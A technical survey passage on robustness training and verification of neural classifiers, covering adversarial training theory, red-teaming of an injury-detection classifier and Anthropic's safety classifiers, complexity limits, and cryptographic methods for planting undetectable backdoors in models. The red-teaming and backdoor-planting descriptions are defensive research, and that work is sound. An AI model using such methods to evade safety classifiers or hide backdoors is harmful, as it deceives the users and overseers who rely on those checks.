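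Limits on the size of the weights also matter because a network can increase its margin just by scaling up its scores. Multiplying all the final scores by 10 turns a margin of 0.01 into 0.1, but it also multiplies L by 10, so the distance ε/L stays the same and the bound does not improve. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), on a loop that trains functions used to prove the stability of control systems, normalises the quantity it tests to address this kind of scaling. It also links the margin to what its verifier requires. If the training margin is too small, every listed input can have zero loss while the verifier still rejects the function, and gradient steps then change nothing.

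### Counting parameters instead of inputs

An older bound uses the same argument but counts parameter settings instead of inputs. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, study a loop that stops when the worst violation is at most a tolerance V. A developer can get a certificate from this loop by tightening the rule by V in advance, which means training with a margin of V.

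Suppose g changes by at most G per unit of change in the parameters. The current setting breaks the newest constraint by more than V, and every later setting satisfies that constraint. So any two settings in the run are more than V/G apart. If there are p parameters and all settings lie in a ball of radius R, only finitely many will fit. Comparing volumes gives at most

(2RG/V + 1)ᵖ

rounds. The formula printed in the paper has RG in place of 2RG, because the proof uses the diameter of a small ball as its radius. Turan and colleagues repeat the slip. It makes the bound too low: an interval of length 1 (R = 0.5) has room for ten points slightly more than 0.1 apart, but with G = 1 and V = 0.1 the printed formula allows only six.

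For neural networks, this bound is usually far worse than the one based on inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Even if 2RG/V were only 1, the bound would be 2¹³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹¹³, compared with 10 billion in the five-input example. Turan and colleagues make the same point about problems with many variables and few inputs, and they use the same kind of spacing argument to prove an input-based bound for one of their methods.

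Real runs can be much shorter than either bound. Mutapcic and Boyd say their loop typically takes far fewer rounds than their formula allows. They used it to choose signal weights for 40 antennas whose exact positions were uncertain, and it met a tolerance of 0.0001 in 20 rounds. That problem is convex in the weights. Their counting argument does not need convexity, but without convexity each optimisation step may be too hard to solve.

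Some problems need an enormous number of rounds, so a better proof cannot always lower the bound. Turan and colleagues describe one with d variables, each between −1 and 1. The cost falls with distance from the origin, but the rule limits that distance to √(d − 1). Every corner of the cube is slightly too far away, at √d, and each constraint on the list can exclude at most one corner. The loop therefore has to list at least 2ᵈ constraints to get close to the best safe cost, whichever ones it chooses. With 20 variables, that is more than a million. The problem is artificial, and it does not show that repairing a typical classifier takes this long.

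With an early-exit verifier, the loop has no general guarantee of ending, yet it repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks that Boetius and colleagues tried. One possible explanation is that gradient-based retraining moves in steps and tends to overshoot the boundary of the rule, accidentally giving many corrected inputs a small margin. Boetius and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

### Finite inputs and finite parameters

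If the set of possible inputs is finite, the loop must end as long as every removal succeeds. The retrained network satisfies the rule at every input on the list, so the verifier never returns the same counterexample twice. In the worst case, the list grows until it contains every input.

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) used this argument for a tool that completes unfinished programs. A programmer leaves gaps in a fast program and supplies a simpler reference program. The tool fills the gaps so that both programs agree on the inputs tried so far, then searches for an input where they differ. If the input has m bits, the loop ends after at most 2ᵐ counterexamples.

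Solar-Lezama and colleagues' tool needed between 3 and 511 rounds on the benchmarks they report. One program reversed the order of 64 bits and so had about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, but the tool completed it in 59 rounds. They found that the number of rounds grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits in the gaps, not with the number of possible inputs.

A neural network on a real computer also has finitely many inputs. Five 32-bit numbers have at most 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. So a loop that checks the network exactly as the computer runs it must end if every removal succeeds, but this limit is far too large to be useful in practice. The margin bound of 10 billion is much smaller because each counterexample rules out a neighbourhood of inputs.

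The loop also always ends when the set of possible parameter settings is finite, as *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) notes for program synthesis. Each counterexample rules out at least the current setting, so the loop never returns to it. With infinitely many possible settings, the loop may or may not end.

Jha and Seshia also prove that replacing arbitrary counterexamples with minimal ones, according to some fixed order, does not let the loop solve any additional problems. This is compatible with the example y = θ − x, where a worst-case verifier ends a loop that an early-exit verifier can keep running, because the two results concern different settings. Jha and Seshia ask whether any learning method could succeed with each kind of counterexample, and their examples are whole numbers. Boetius and colleagues fix the learning method, which always chooses the correction with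 the lowest objective value. If a margin is added to that method, the loop also ends with the early-exit verifier.

More recent guarantees still depend on finiteness. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves that its repair loop ends if the controller divides the possible situations into finitely many groups and the verifier checks only a fixed number of steps ahead. The proof also assumes that the repair step always finds a repair when one exists, which gradient descent cannot guarantee.

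A network may be repairable even if the loop runs forever. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet its specification. For ReLU networks with linear specifications, an algorithm can in principle decide this, even when the parameters can take any real value. A different method could therefore find a repair, or prove that none exists, when the loop never stops.

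## Using an attacker in place of a verifier

A verifier may be too slow for a large network, and some rules, such as a ban on violent text, have no formal specification to verify. In these cases, developers often run the loop with a falsifier instead. They attack the classifier, train it on the attacks that succeed, and attack it again. This is called adversarial training.

With a falsifier, the loop stops when the attack finds no counterexample. This never produces a certificate, because the attack can miss counterexamples that exist. Suppose a network has five faults that appear one after another, and the attack finds each with probability 90%. The chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the loop has about a 41% chance of stopping too early. Repeating the attack helps if it misses faults by chance, but not if it has a systematic weakness, like the attack that made Flinkow and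 colleagues' Gödel-logic networks seem robust.

### A linear classifier that never settles

Adversarial training can also go on forever, even with a perfect attack on a simple classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear classifier with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The classifier multiplies each input number, or feature, by a weight, adds the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Each feature has a mean of μ in class 1 and −μ in class −1, and the features are independent within each class.

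The attacker can change every feature by up to ε. In each round, the attacker makes the worst possible change to every example, and the trainer then finds the weights w that minimise the loss on the changed examples:

average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. The trainer uses only the latest attacked examples and discards the earlier ones.

Suppose a weak feature has a mean of 0.1 in class 1, with the signs reversed in class −1, and ε is 0.3. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.3 from the feature in class 1, which moves its mean to −0.2. The feature now points to the wrong class, so its next weight is negative or zero. If the weight is negative, the attacker adds 0.3 instead, which moves the mean to 0.4, and the next weight is positive or zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that this happens to every feature whose mean is smaller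 than ε.

We can track the weight exactly if this is the only feature, its value always equals its mean, and λ = 1. The loss is then lowest when the weight equals the feature's mean after the attack.

| Round | Weight before | Mean after attack | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The weight alternates between −0.2 and 0.4 forever, and every classifier in the run misclassifies every attacked example. The classifier with weight −0.2 also misclassifies the original examples.

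In general the next weight can also be zero, so the sign rule alone does not prevent convergence. Balcan and colleagues rule out convergence by adding conditions. One feature gives the correct class with some fixed probability, and all the others are weak. For every weak feature, ε is more than twice the mean, as in the example, and the variance is bounded. If there are enough weak features and λ is large enough, the weights never converge, because the weak features keep a substantial share of the weight in every round.

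### A robust solution that the loop misses

A robust classifier does exist in this setting, as part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither the attacker nor the trainer can do better by changing alone. In the one-feature example, the attacker shifts the mean by only 0.1, to zero. The feature then carries no information about the class, so the best weight is zero. At that weight, no other shift would increase the loss, so the attacker cannot do better either. Balcan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in their setting, that every equilibrium has the same classifier, and that this classifier gives no weight to weak features.

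They can find it by putting the worst-case attack into the loss before training. In the example the loss becomes

1 − 0.1w + 0.3|w| + w²/2,

which is lowest at w = 0. Adversarial training picks the best weight against the previous attack, while this loss accounts for how the attack will change when the weight does.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that was correct 70% of the time. Adversarial training reached 100% accuracy on the original examples, but an attack could overturn every correct answer. The other method scored 70% with or without an attack, which is the most the strong feature allows. But it relies on a formula for the worst-case input, which exists for linear classifiers but generally not for neural networks. The researchers leave neural networks to future work.

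The result is less worrying in practice, partly because developers commonly run a new attack before each small training step, whereas the theorem assumes that the trainer fully optimises the weights between attacks. Balcan and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier that told handwritten zeros from ones. With one training step per attack, both methods were about equally robust. With two steps, adversarial training lost 10 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and with three it lost almost 20.

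A developer can also keep the old counterexamples, as the train-verify-train loop does. In the one-feature example, the best weight is then the average of all the attacked means so far, which is −0.2 after one round, 0.1 after two and 0 after three. After n rounds, the weight is at most 0.4/n from zero. It now converges to zero, but the attack still succeeds whenever the weight is not exactly zero.

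### Perfect attackers and the Littlestone dimension

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, study what a loop can achieve when the attacker never misses a counterexample. Given a classifier and a labelled example, their perfect attack oracle either confirms that the classifier is right on every permitted variation of the example or returns one that the classifier gets wrong. In this report's terms, the oracle is a complete verifier for the region around one example. The training algorithm isn't given the set of permitted variations and can get information about it only from the oracle.

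Their simplest algorithm calls the oracle on each training example in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a counterexample, the algorithm adds it to a list with the correct label and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass without a counterexample. It uses an online learner for the updates, which receives examples one at a time, predicts each label and then sees the correct one. Some online learners have a proven limit on the total number of mistakes they can make. Since every counterexample is a mistake, this also limits the number of updates in the loop.

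The lowest possible limit depends on the family of classifiers the learner can choose from. Nick Littlestone proved in 1987 that this limit equals a number now called the Littlestone dimension, as *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) explains. The dimension can be defined with a tree of questions. For example, in the family of thresholds on a line, the classifier with threshold t answers "yes" if x is at least t. The first question in the tree is how to classify x = 0.5, and the next point is 0.25 after a "yes" or 0.75 after a "no".

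| Answer at 0.5 | Next point | Answer there | A threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | 0.25 | No | 0.4 |
| No | 0.75 | Yes | 0.6 |
| No | 0.75 | No | 0.8 |

Every sequence of answers fits some threshold, so whatever the learner predicts, an opponent can call both predictions wrong without contradicting the earlier answers. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree in which every sequence of answers fits some threshold in the family. For thresholds on a line, we can always add another level because another threshold fits between any two points, so the dimension is infinite and an opponent can force mistakes forever. If the family has only 1,024 thresholds, each level can at best halve the number that still fit, and the dimension is 10.

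*Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) describes a method that limits the learner's mistakes when the dimension is finite. At each new point, the learner divides the classifiers that still fit into those that answer "yes" and those that answer "no", and predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. If that answer is wrong, the remaining group has a lower dimension than the two groups had together. Otherwise both groups would have trees of the full depth, and joining these under the new point would make a deeper tree than the dimension allows. With 1,024 thresholds, the loop therefore finds at most 10 counterexamples and makes at most 11 passes through the training data, provided that at least one threshold is right on every permitted variation.

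Montasser and colleagues prove that a family of classifiers can be learned robustly with a perfect attack oracle, for any set of permitted variations, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Learning robustly means that, with high probability, the final classifier is open to attack on only a small fraction of new examples. A successful run therefore does not certify inputs outside the regions that the oracle checked. To show that learning fails when the dimension is infinite, they use an opponent who secretly chooses one of many sets of variations. The learner needs oracle calls to identify the set, and no fixed number of calls is always enough.

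### What the theorem implies for neural networks

A single neuron with an adjustable bias can act as any threshold on a line, so a family of neural networks with real-valued parameters normally has infinite Littlestone dimension. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* reports that researchers know of few interesting infinite families whose Littlestone dimension is finite. Because the dimension is infinite for these networks, no algorithm can guarantee learning them robustly for every set of variations with a fixed number of oracle calls.

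The theorem does not show that a train-verify-train loop will run forever on a particular specification, because the developer in that loop knows the permitted inputs in advance. With this knowledge, a family is robustly learnable if its VC dimension is finite, according to earlier work that Montasser and colleagues cite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can answer "yes" at the lower of two points and "no" at the higher.

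Real networks also have a finite number of parameter settings. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so with 32 bits each it has at most 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ settings. A learner that predicts by majority vote among all the settings that fit the examples so far makes at most 416,000 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining settings. This is far fewer than the 10 billion rounds in the earlier five-input example, but no computer could count the votes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a similar case, an algorithm that makes at most one mistake but can take exponential time in each round.

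A margin can make the number of mistakes finite even with real-valued parameters. Suppose a threshold lies between 0 and 1, and no input comes within 0.001 of it. A learner that always guesses the midpoint of the remaining interval at least halves that interval with each mistake, so it makes at most ten. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) proves a limit for networks whose inputs keep a margin of at least γ at every neuron. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

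log(number of classes) / γ^(4L+2),

where L is the number of layers. With three layers and γ = 0.1, the denominator alone multiplies the limit by 10¹⁴. The paper leaves open whether the limit has to grow exponentially with depth. An attacker can also look for inputs close to a boundary, where the margin assumption fails.

Most real attackers are imperfect. For an attacker that doesn't adapt over time, Montasser and colleagues keep updating the classifier until one version survives a long run of attacks. A classifier that fails against 1% of attacks has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 in a row, so surviving a long run is good evidence of robustness, but only to that attacker. The guarantee does not cover ordinary adversarial training. Montasser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had proved that such training produces classifiers that resist future attacks, even from the attacker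 used in training.

### A loop with human attackers

Nobody has a formula for whether a sentence describes an injury, so a loop that trains a classifier to detect injuries needs people to recognise the counterexamples. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues ran such a loop in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and their classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was newly injured. They treated a single missed injury as a catastrophic failure, to stand in for more serious risks.

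They began with 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, of which 10% contained injuries, and trained a classifier with 304 million parameters. Three rounds of attack followed:

- Contractors wrote snippets that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 training examples.
- A language model paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514.
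- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

People labelled the results of each round, and the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data rather than the amount. The final system rejected a snippet if the classifier gave it more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This strict threshold hardly affected the quality of the stories, as judged by human raters.

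| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to fool the classifier but did not measurably reduce failures on ordinary text. Two misses in 2,447 are too few to show a small improvement, since the true failure rate could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.3%.

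In the same experiment, snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier ones, so Ziegler and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining faults had been there from the start. The attackers were mostly finding faults that earlier rounds had missed, rather than new ones created by retraining.

Their organisation, Redwood Research, was more critical in a follow-up later that year, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Redwood had hoped for a system with no injurious outputs that anyone could find, and said the result fell well short of that. After the paper came out, a researcher took about 40 minutes to write a snippet in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the snippet a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

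The retraining step had also worked poorly. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier still labelled as safe more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets held out from training, although most tool-assisted snippets contained injuries. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Redwood had updated the classifier only once while collecting these snippets, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The contractors also wrote mostly borderline cases, which taught the classifier little about obvious injuries. Because of these weaknesses, Redwood did not treat the project as proof that adversarial training cannot work.

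### Later results on text

Automated attacks allow many more rounds. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam. Each round added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and the classifier trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

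These classifiers also resisted a weaker attack they had not trained on. But the benefit could disappear when the attacker changed a different part of the text, and none of the models reliably resisted changes at the beginning of the text. For a model of a given size, the attack succeeded more often if attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders of very large models might eventually have the advantage. They warn that resisting the best current attacks does not guarantee safety against future ones.

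Other researchers have found the same problem with transfer between attacks. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a comparison of defences for text classifiers, reports that several common forms of adversarial training often overfit to specific attack patterns. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured the effect on models that score texts, including one that ranks passages by their relevance to a search. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded against this ranking model. One edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, and the other inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage to raise its score.

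| Training | Editing attack succeeds | Insertion attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 21.1% |
| Against editing | 75.6% | 23.0% |
| Against insertion | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| Against several kinds of attack | 80.8% | 0.3% |

Training against one kind of attack did not protect the model from the other. Training against both helped with each and slightly improved ordinary performance, but no method stopped either attack completely. The editing attack could make up to 512 rounds of changes, and Tamber and colleagues found that smaller limits made the models look more robust than they were.

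AI companies also rely on attackers to test the text classifiers they use to block dangerous requests and answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system from Anthropic that people spent thousands of hours trying to defeat, many of them through a programme that paid for successful attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions by the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries and the hours needed to find one. The version built for production did best. Like the minutes per failure in the injury project, these figures can show that one classifier is harder to defeat than another, but not how many vulnerabilities remain.

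## How hard it is to find safe parameters at all

A train-verify-train loop can succeed only if some setting of the parameters makes the network both safe and accurate. Even if such a setting exists, a computer may need far too long to find it, and someone who receives the finished network may be unable to confirm that it is safe. Theorists have studied these three problems separately, and the results get less encouraging from the first to the last.

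### Provable networks exist

Neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like (the universal approximation theorem). So if a task has a safe solution with continuous scores, some network comes close to it. But a fast verifier might fail to prove that this network is safe, just as interval arithmetic failed on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that a network can approximate a function closely and also be easy to verify. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error δ above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and interval arithmetic on that network gives output bounds within δ of the function's minimum and maximum on every box of inputs.

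The way a network computes a function matters here. Take a function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two small networks compute it exactly:

- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, the true output lies between 0 and 1. In the first network, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2]. In the second, 1 − ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 1] and the outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], which is exact.

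To build such a network for any function, Baader and colleagues cut the function horizontally into thin slices. They assemble each slice from "bumps", small networks that output 1 on one box of inputs and 0 a short distance away. The output for a slice always stays within that slice's range, and at most four slices add to the error, so the total error stays small.

It follows that if a complete verifier can prove an accurate network safe, there is another network of about the same accuracy that interval arithmetic can prove safe. According to Baader and colleagues, if a developer fails to find it, either the network they used was too small or the optimiser failed. Baader and colleagues give no method for training such a network and don't say how large it must be.

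The small error δ is necessary. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some sets of three points on a line, interval arithmetic cannot completely prove the classification for any ReLU network. Tighter methods avoid some of these limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that certain linear bounds can be exact for any convex piecewise-linear function of one input, while interval arithmetic cannot be exact for all of them.

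Provable networks exist even when arithmetic is rounded. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for floating-point networks, which round their results as a computer does. For any rounded target function, some floating-point network has interval bounds that exactly match the function's range.

### Why there is no fast way to build them

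In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the existence theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid. They also asked whether a computer can build these networks efficiently, since the known constructions grow exponentially with the size of the input space.

Suppose a program could quickly convert any network into an equivalent one that suits interval arithmetic. One pass of interval arithmetic over the new network would then approximate the output range of the old one. A network can encode a logic puzzle, with an output near 1 for a solution and near 0 for anything else, so its range shows whether the puzzle has a solution. The conversion program would therefore give a fast way to tell whether such puzzles have solutions.

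Accepting a rough answer does not help much. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.5 is acceptable, we can always answer "0.5" without looking at the network. For any smaller error, Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can convert every network, even if the original is already robust. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification remains coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four nodes wide.

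### "There exist parameters such that for all inputs"

Instead of converting an existing network, a developer could train a robust one from examples. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, so the amount of data is not the main obstacle. The result doesn't cover the computation needed to find good parameters.

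To see how much, we can compare robust training with an attack. An attack succeeds if there exists an input x′ near x that changes the predicted class, and anyone can check a proposed x′ by running the network. Robust training asks a longer question:

there exist parameters θ such that, for all inputs x′ near x, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x).

A proposed θ is harder to check, because checking it means ruling out every x′. Questions of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. NP is on the first level, and each higher level adds another switch between "there exists" and "for all". Most theorists believe that every level contains problems harder than any on the level below. If two levels were equal, the hierarchy would "collapse".

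Attacking a ReLU classifier is only NP-complete, but Marro and Lombardi prove that finding robust parameters is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for robustness around a single input. Their proof starts from a logic puzzle with two groups of variables, a and b. The puzzle asks whether some choice of a makes a formula R(a, b) false for every b. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1976 that this puzzle is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They turn it into a network as follows:

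1. The adjustable parameters store the values of a, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. The inputs represent b. Each input number lies between 0 and 1 and counts as true if it is above 0.5.
3. The network predicts class 1 when R(a, b) is true and class 0 when it is false. At the central point, where every input is exactly 0.5, it always predicts class 0.
4. The specification requires the same class at every input within 0.5 of the central point, which covers every possible b.

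The network is robust exactly when R(a, b) is false for every b, so finding robust parameters solves the puzzle. A ReLU network's output cannot jump from 0 to 1 at a single point, but it can rise from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring input values because the inputs have a limited number of digits.

Suppose R is true when exactly one of a and b is true, and the loop starts with a false. The verifier returns "b is true" as a counterexample, and retraining makes a true. The verifier then returns "b is false". No value of a works for both inputs, so the loop ends without a robust network. Each input has a value of a that works for it, so the difficulty comes from having to choose one value for both.

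### Which parameters count as valid

If the developer could choose any parameters, finding safe ones would be easy. A network with all its weights set to zero gives every input the same scores, so it is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier. Marro and Lombardi therefore include a quick test, v, of whether the parameters are valid. In their proof, only parameters of 0 or 1 are valid. The test could also require a minimum accuracy on a set of examples.

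In their theorem, they write this condition as an implication: there exists θ such that, if v(θ) = 1, the network is robust. Read literally, any invalid θ would satisfy it, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. They mean that θ must be valid and the network must be robust, as the proof in the appendix requires.

The proof fixes every weight except those that store *a*. A developer who can adjust all the weights may find an easy solution that the theorem's test would exclude.

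### What this means for the number of rounds

The theorem limits how quickly any train-verify-train loop can work in general. Verification is a search for one bad input, and counterexample removal is a search for valid parameters that work at every listed input. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to either search, so both problems are in NP.

Suppose that some loop solved every instance in polynomially many rounds, so that the number of rounds grew no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A computer with instant answers to NP problems could then run the whole loop in polynomial time and so solve a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, which would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. Unless the hierarchy collapses, every such loop therefore needs more than polynomially many rounds on some networks. This is true even if the verifier always returns the worst violation, because a computer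 can find that violation by solving a series of NP problems.

The inputs in this setting have a limited number of digits, so the loop always ends if it solves each step exactly. The theorem is about how long that takes.

### Are the worst cases rare?

Real networks may look nothing like the ones in the proof. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose these networks without considering how likely they are to occur. A result about typical networks would need assumptions about the training data, and such results are hard to prove. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows and doesn't establish how hard any one network is, so it is compatible with Boetius and colleagues' loop having repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks within three hours each.

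Marro and Lombardi still expect the gap to matter in practice. They point out that logic puzzles of the "there exists, for all" kind are much harder for current solvers than ordinary ones, and that attackers have repeatedly broken new defences for classifiers, including defensive distillation and several detectors of attacked inputs.

The broken defences are weak evidence for the complexity explanation, because Marro and Lombardi list other advantages attackers have. An attacker needs to find only one bad input in the large region the defender has to protect. The attacker can also study the finished classifier, and the defender can't give up much accuracy. Any of these could explain why the defences were broken, even if the polynomial hierarchy collapsed.

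Earlier results include both easy and hard cases. For classifiers based on polynomials of degree two, a fast algorithm either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. But researchers have used cryptography to build classification tasks for which learning a robust classifier is as hard as solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Hard cases can therefore be typical of a task, at least when someone designs the task that way.

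### A fixed network can be too small

More computing time doesn't help if the chosen architecture contains no safe and accurate network. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) constructs tasks where this happens. The inputs fall into stripes that alternate between two classes and become narrower towards one edge. Here are four data points from one such task, where δ is a tiny positive number.

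| First coordinate | Second coordinate | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.400 | δ | 1 |
| 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.222 | δ | 1 |

The first coordinate determines the true class. But a small network can classify every point correctly by dividing the second coordinate by δ. It will also do well on test data with the same pattern, although a change of size δ in the second coordinate flips its classification.

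A stable network has to use the first coordinate, so its output must rise and fall as the stripes alternate. The output of a ReLU network of fixed size can do this only a limited number of times. With enough data points, every network of that size is either wrong or unstable at some of them, so no retraining method can succeed. A larger network can be both accurate and stable, but its size has to grow with the number of data points.

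The theorem requires at least a constant times P^1.5 data points, where P is the product of (nodes + 1) over all hidden layers. For an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 nodes, this is 51⁹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ points, times the unspecified constant. The guaranteed stable distance around each point also shrinks with the fourth power of the number of points. Still, the theorem gives a developer a reason to try a larger network when the loop keeps failing.

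### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a good network can exist even when no algorithm can reliably find it. They assume that the algorithm can read the training inputs only approximately, to any finite number of digits.

In the table, a small network can fit all the points if δ is positive, however small, but no such network can if δ is exactly zero and there are enough points. An algorithm that has read finitely many digits of δ, all of them zero, cannot determine which case holds. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for suitable training sets, no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute the outputs of a near-optimal network with probability greater than 1/2.

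This obstacle disappears if the goal is only to fit the stored data, because a computer can read every digit of a 32-bit number. If the parameters are also 32-bit numbers, there are finitely many settings. An exhaustive search would find the best one, but it would take far too long, so computing time is again the practical limit.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, prove similar results for inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from an MRI scan that has fewer measurements than the image has pixels. These networks output images or other lists of numbers, so they are not classifiers. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which all of the following hold:

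- Accurate networks exist, but no training algorithm can produce one that is correct to K digits with a probability above 1/2.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but may need arbitrarily many training examples.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a fixed number of examples.

Giving up a little accuracy can therefore make an impossible task easy. These results also assume approximate data. Colbrook and colleagues give conditions, which often hold in MRI, under which an algorithm can compute networks that are both stable and accurate. Stability is of little use without accuracy. For example, they describe a network trained on images of ellipses that was quite stable but almost entirely erased a detail of a kind it had not seen in training.

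### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank can easily measure accuracy on past cases, but it also needs to know whether a tiny change to an application could reverse a decision. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example to show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company can hide such a weakness from any efficient inspector.

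The first method uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a hidden check to the classifier that treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. The company could then sell applicants the right changes to the last few digits of their applications.

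Without the key, no efficient search can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so ordinary tests and attacks won't reveal the change. However, an inspector who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second method hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights the training algorithm draws at random and never changes. The company replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input then flips the sign of every hidden node, which changes the predicted class. For networks that use cosines, detecting this is as hard as the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography. A similar method works for ReLU networks under a different assumption. Anyone who sees an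 input before and after the change can easily copy the backdoor by subtracting one from the other to get the key.

### What backdoors imply for certificates

Suppose a training method always produces robust networks, and a company can make backdoored networks that no efficient verifier can tell apart from them. A sound verifier, which never certifies an unsafe network, must reject all the backdoored ones. If it is also efficient, it must reject nearly all the robust ones too, because otherwise its verdicts would tell the two kinds apart. A sound verifier must therefore be slow or leave most of the robust networks uncertified.

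Goldwasser and colleagues write that this reasoning applies to any conceivable robust training algorithm. It holds for inspectors who can only run the classifier on inputs of their choice, but an inspector who has the weights can sometimes detect the backdoor. If a training method always produces networks that interval arithmetic can prove robust, the inspector can repeat the calculation, and a backdoored network will fail it. So a white-box undetectable backdoor cannot exist for that method.

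The constructions also require a dishonest trainer. Ordinary training does not use cryptography to hide a classifier's faults, so verifiers can still find many of them.

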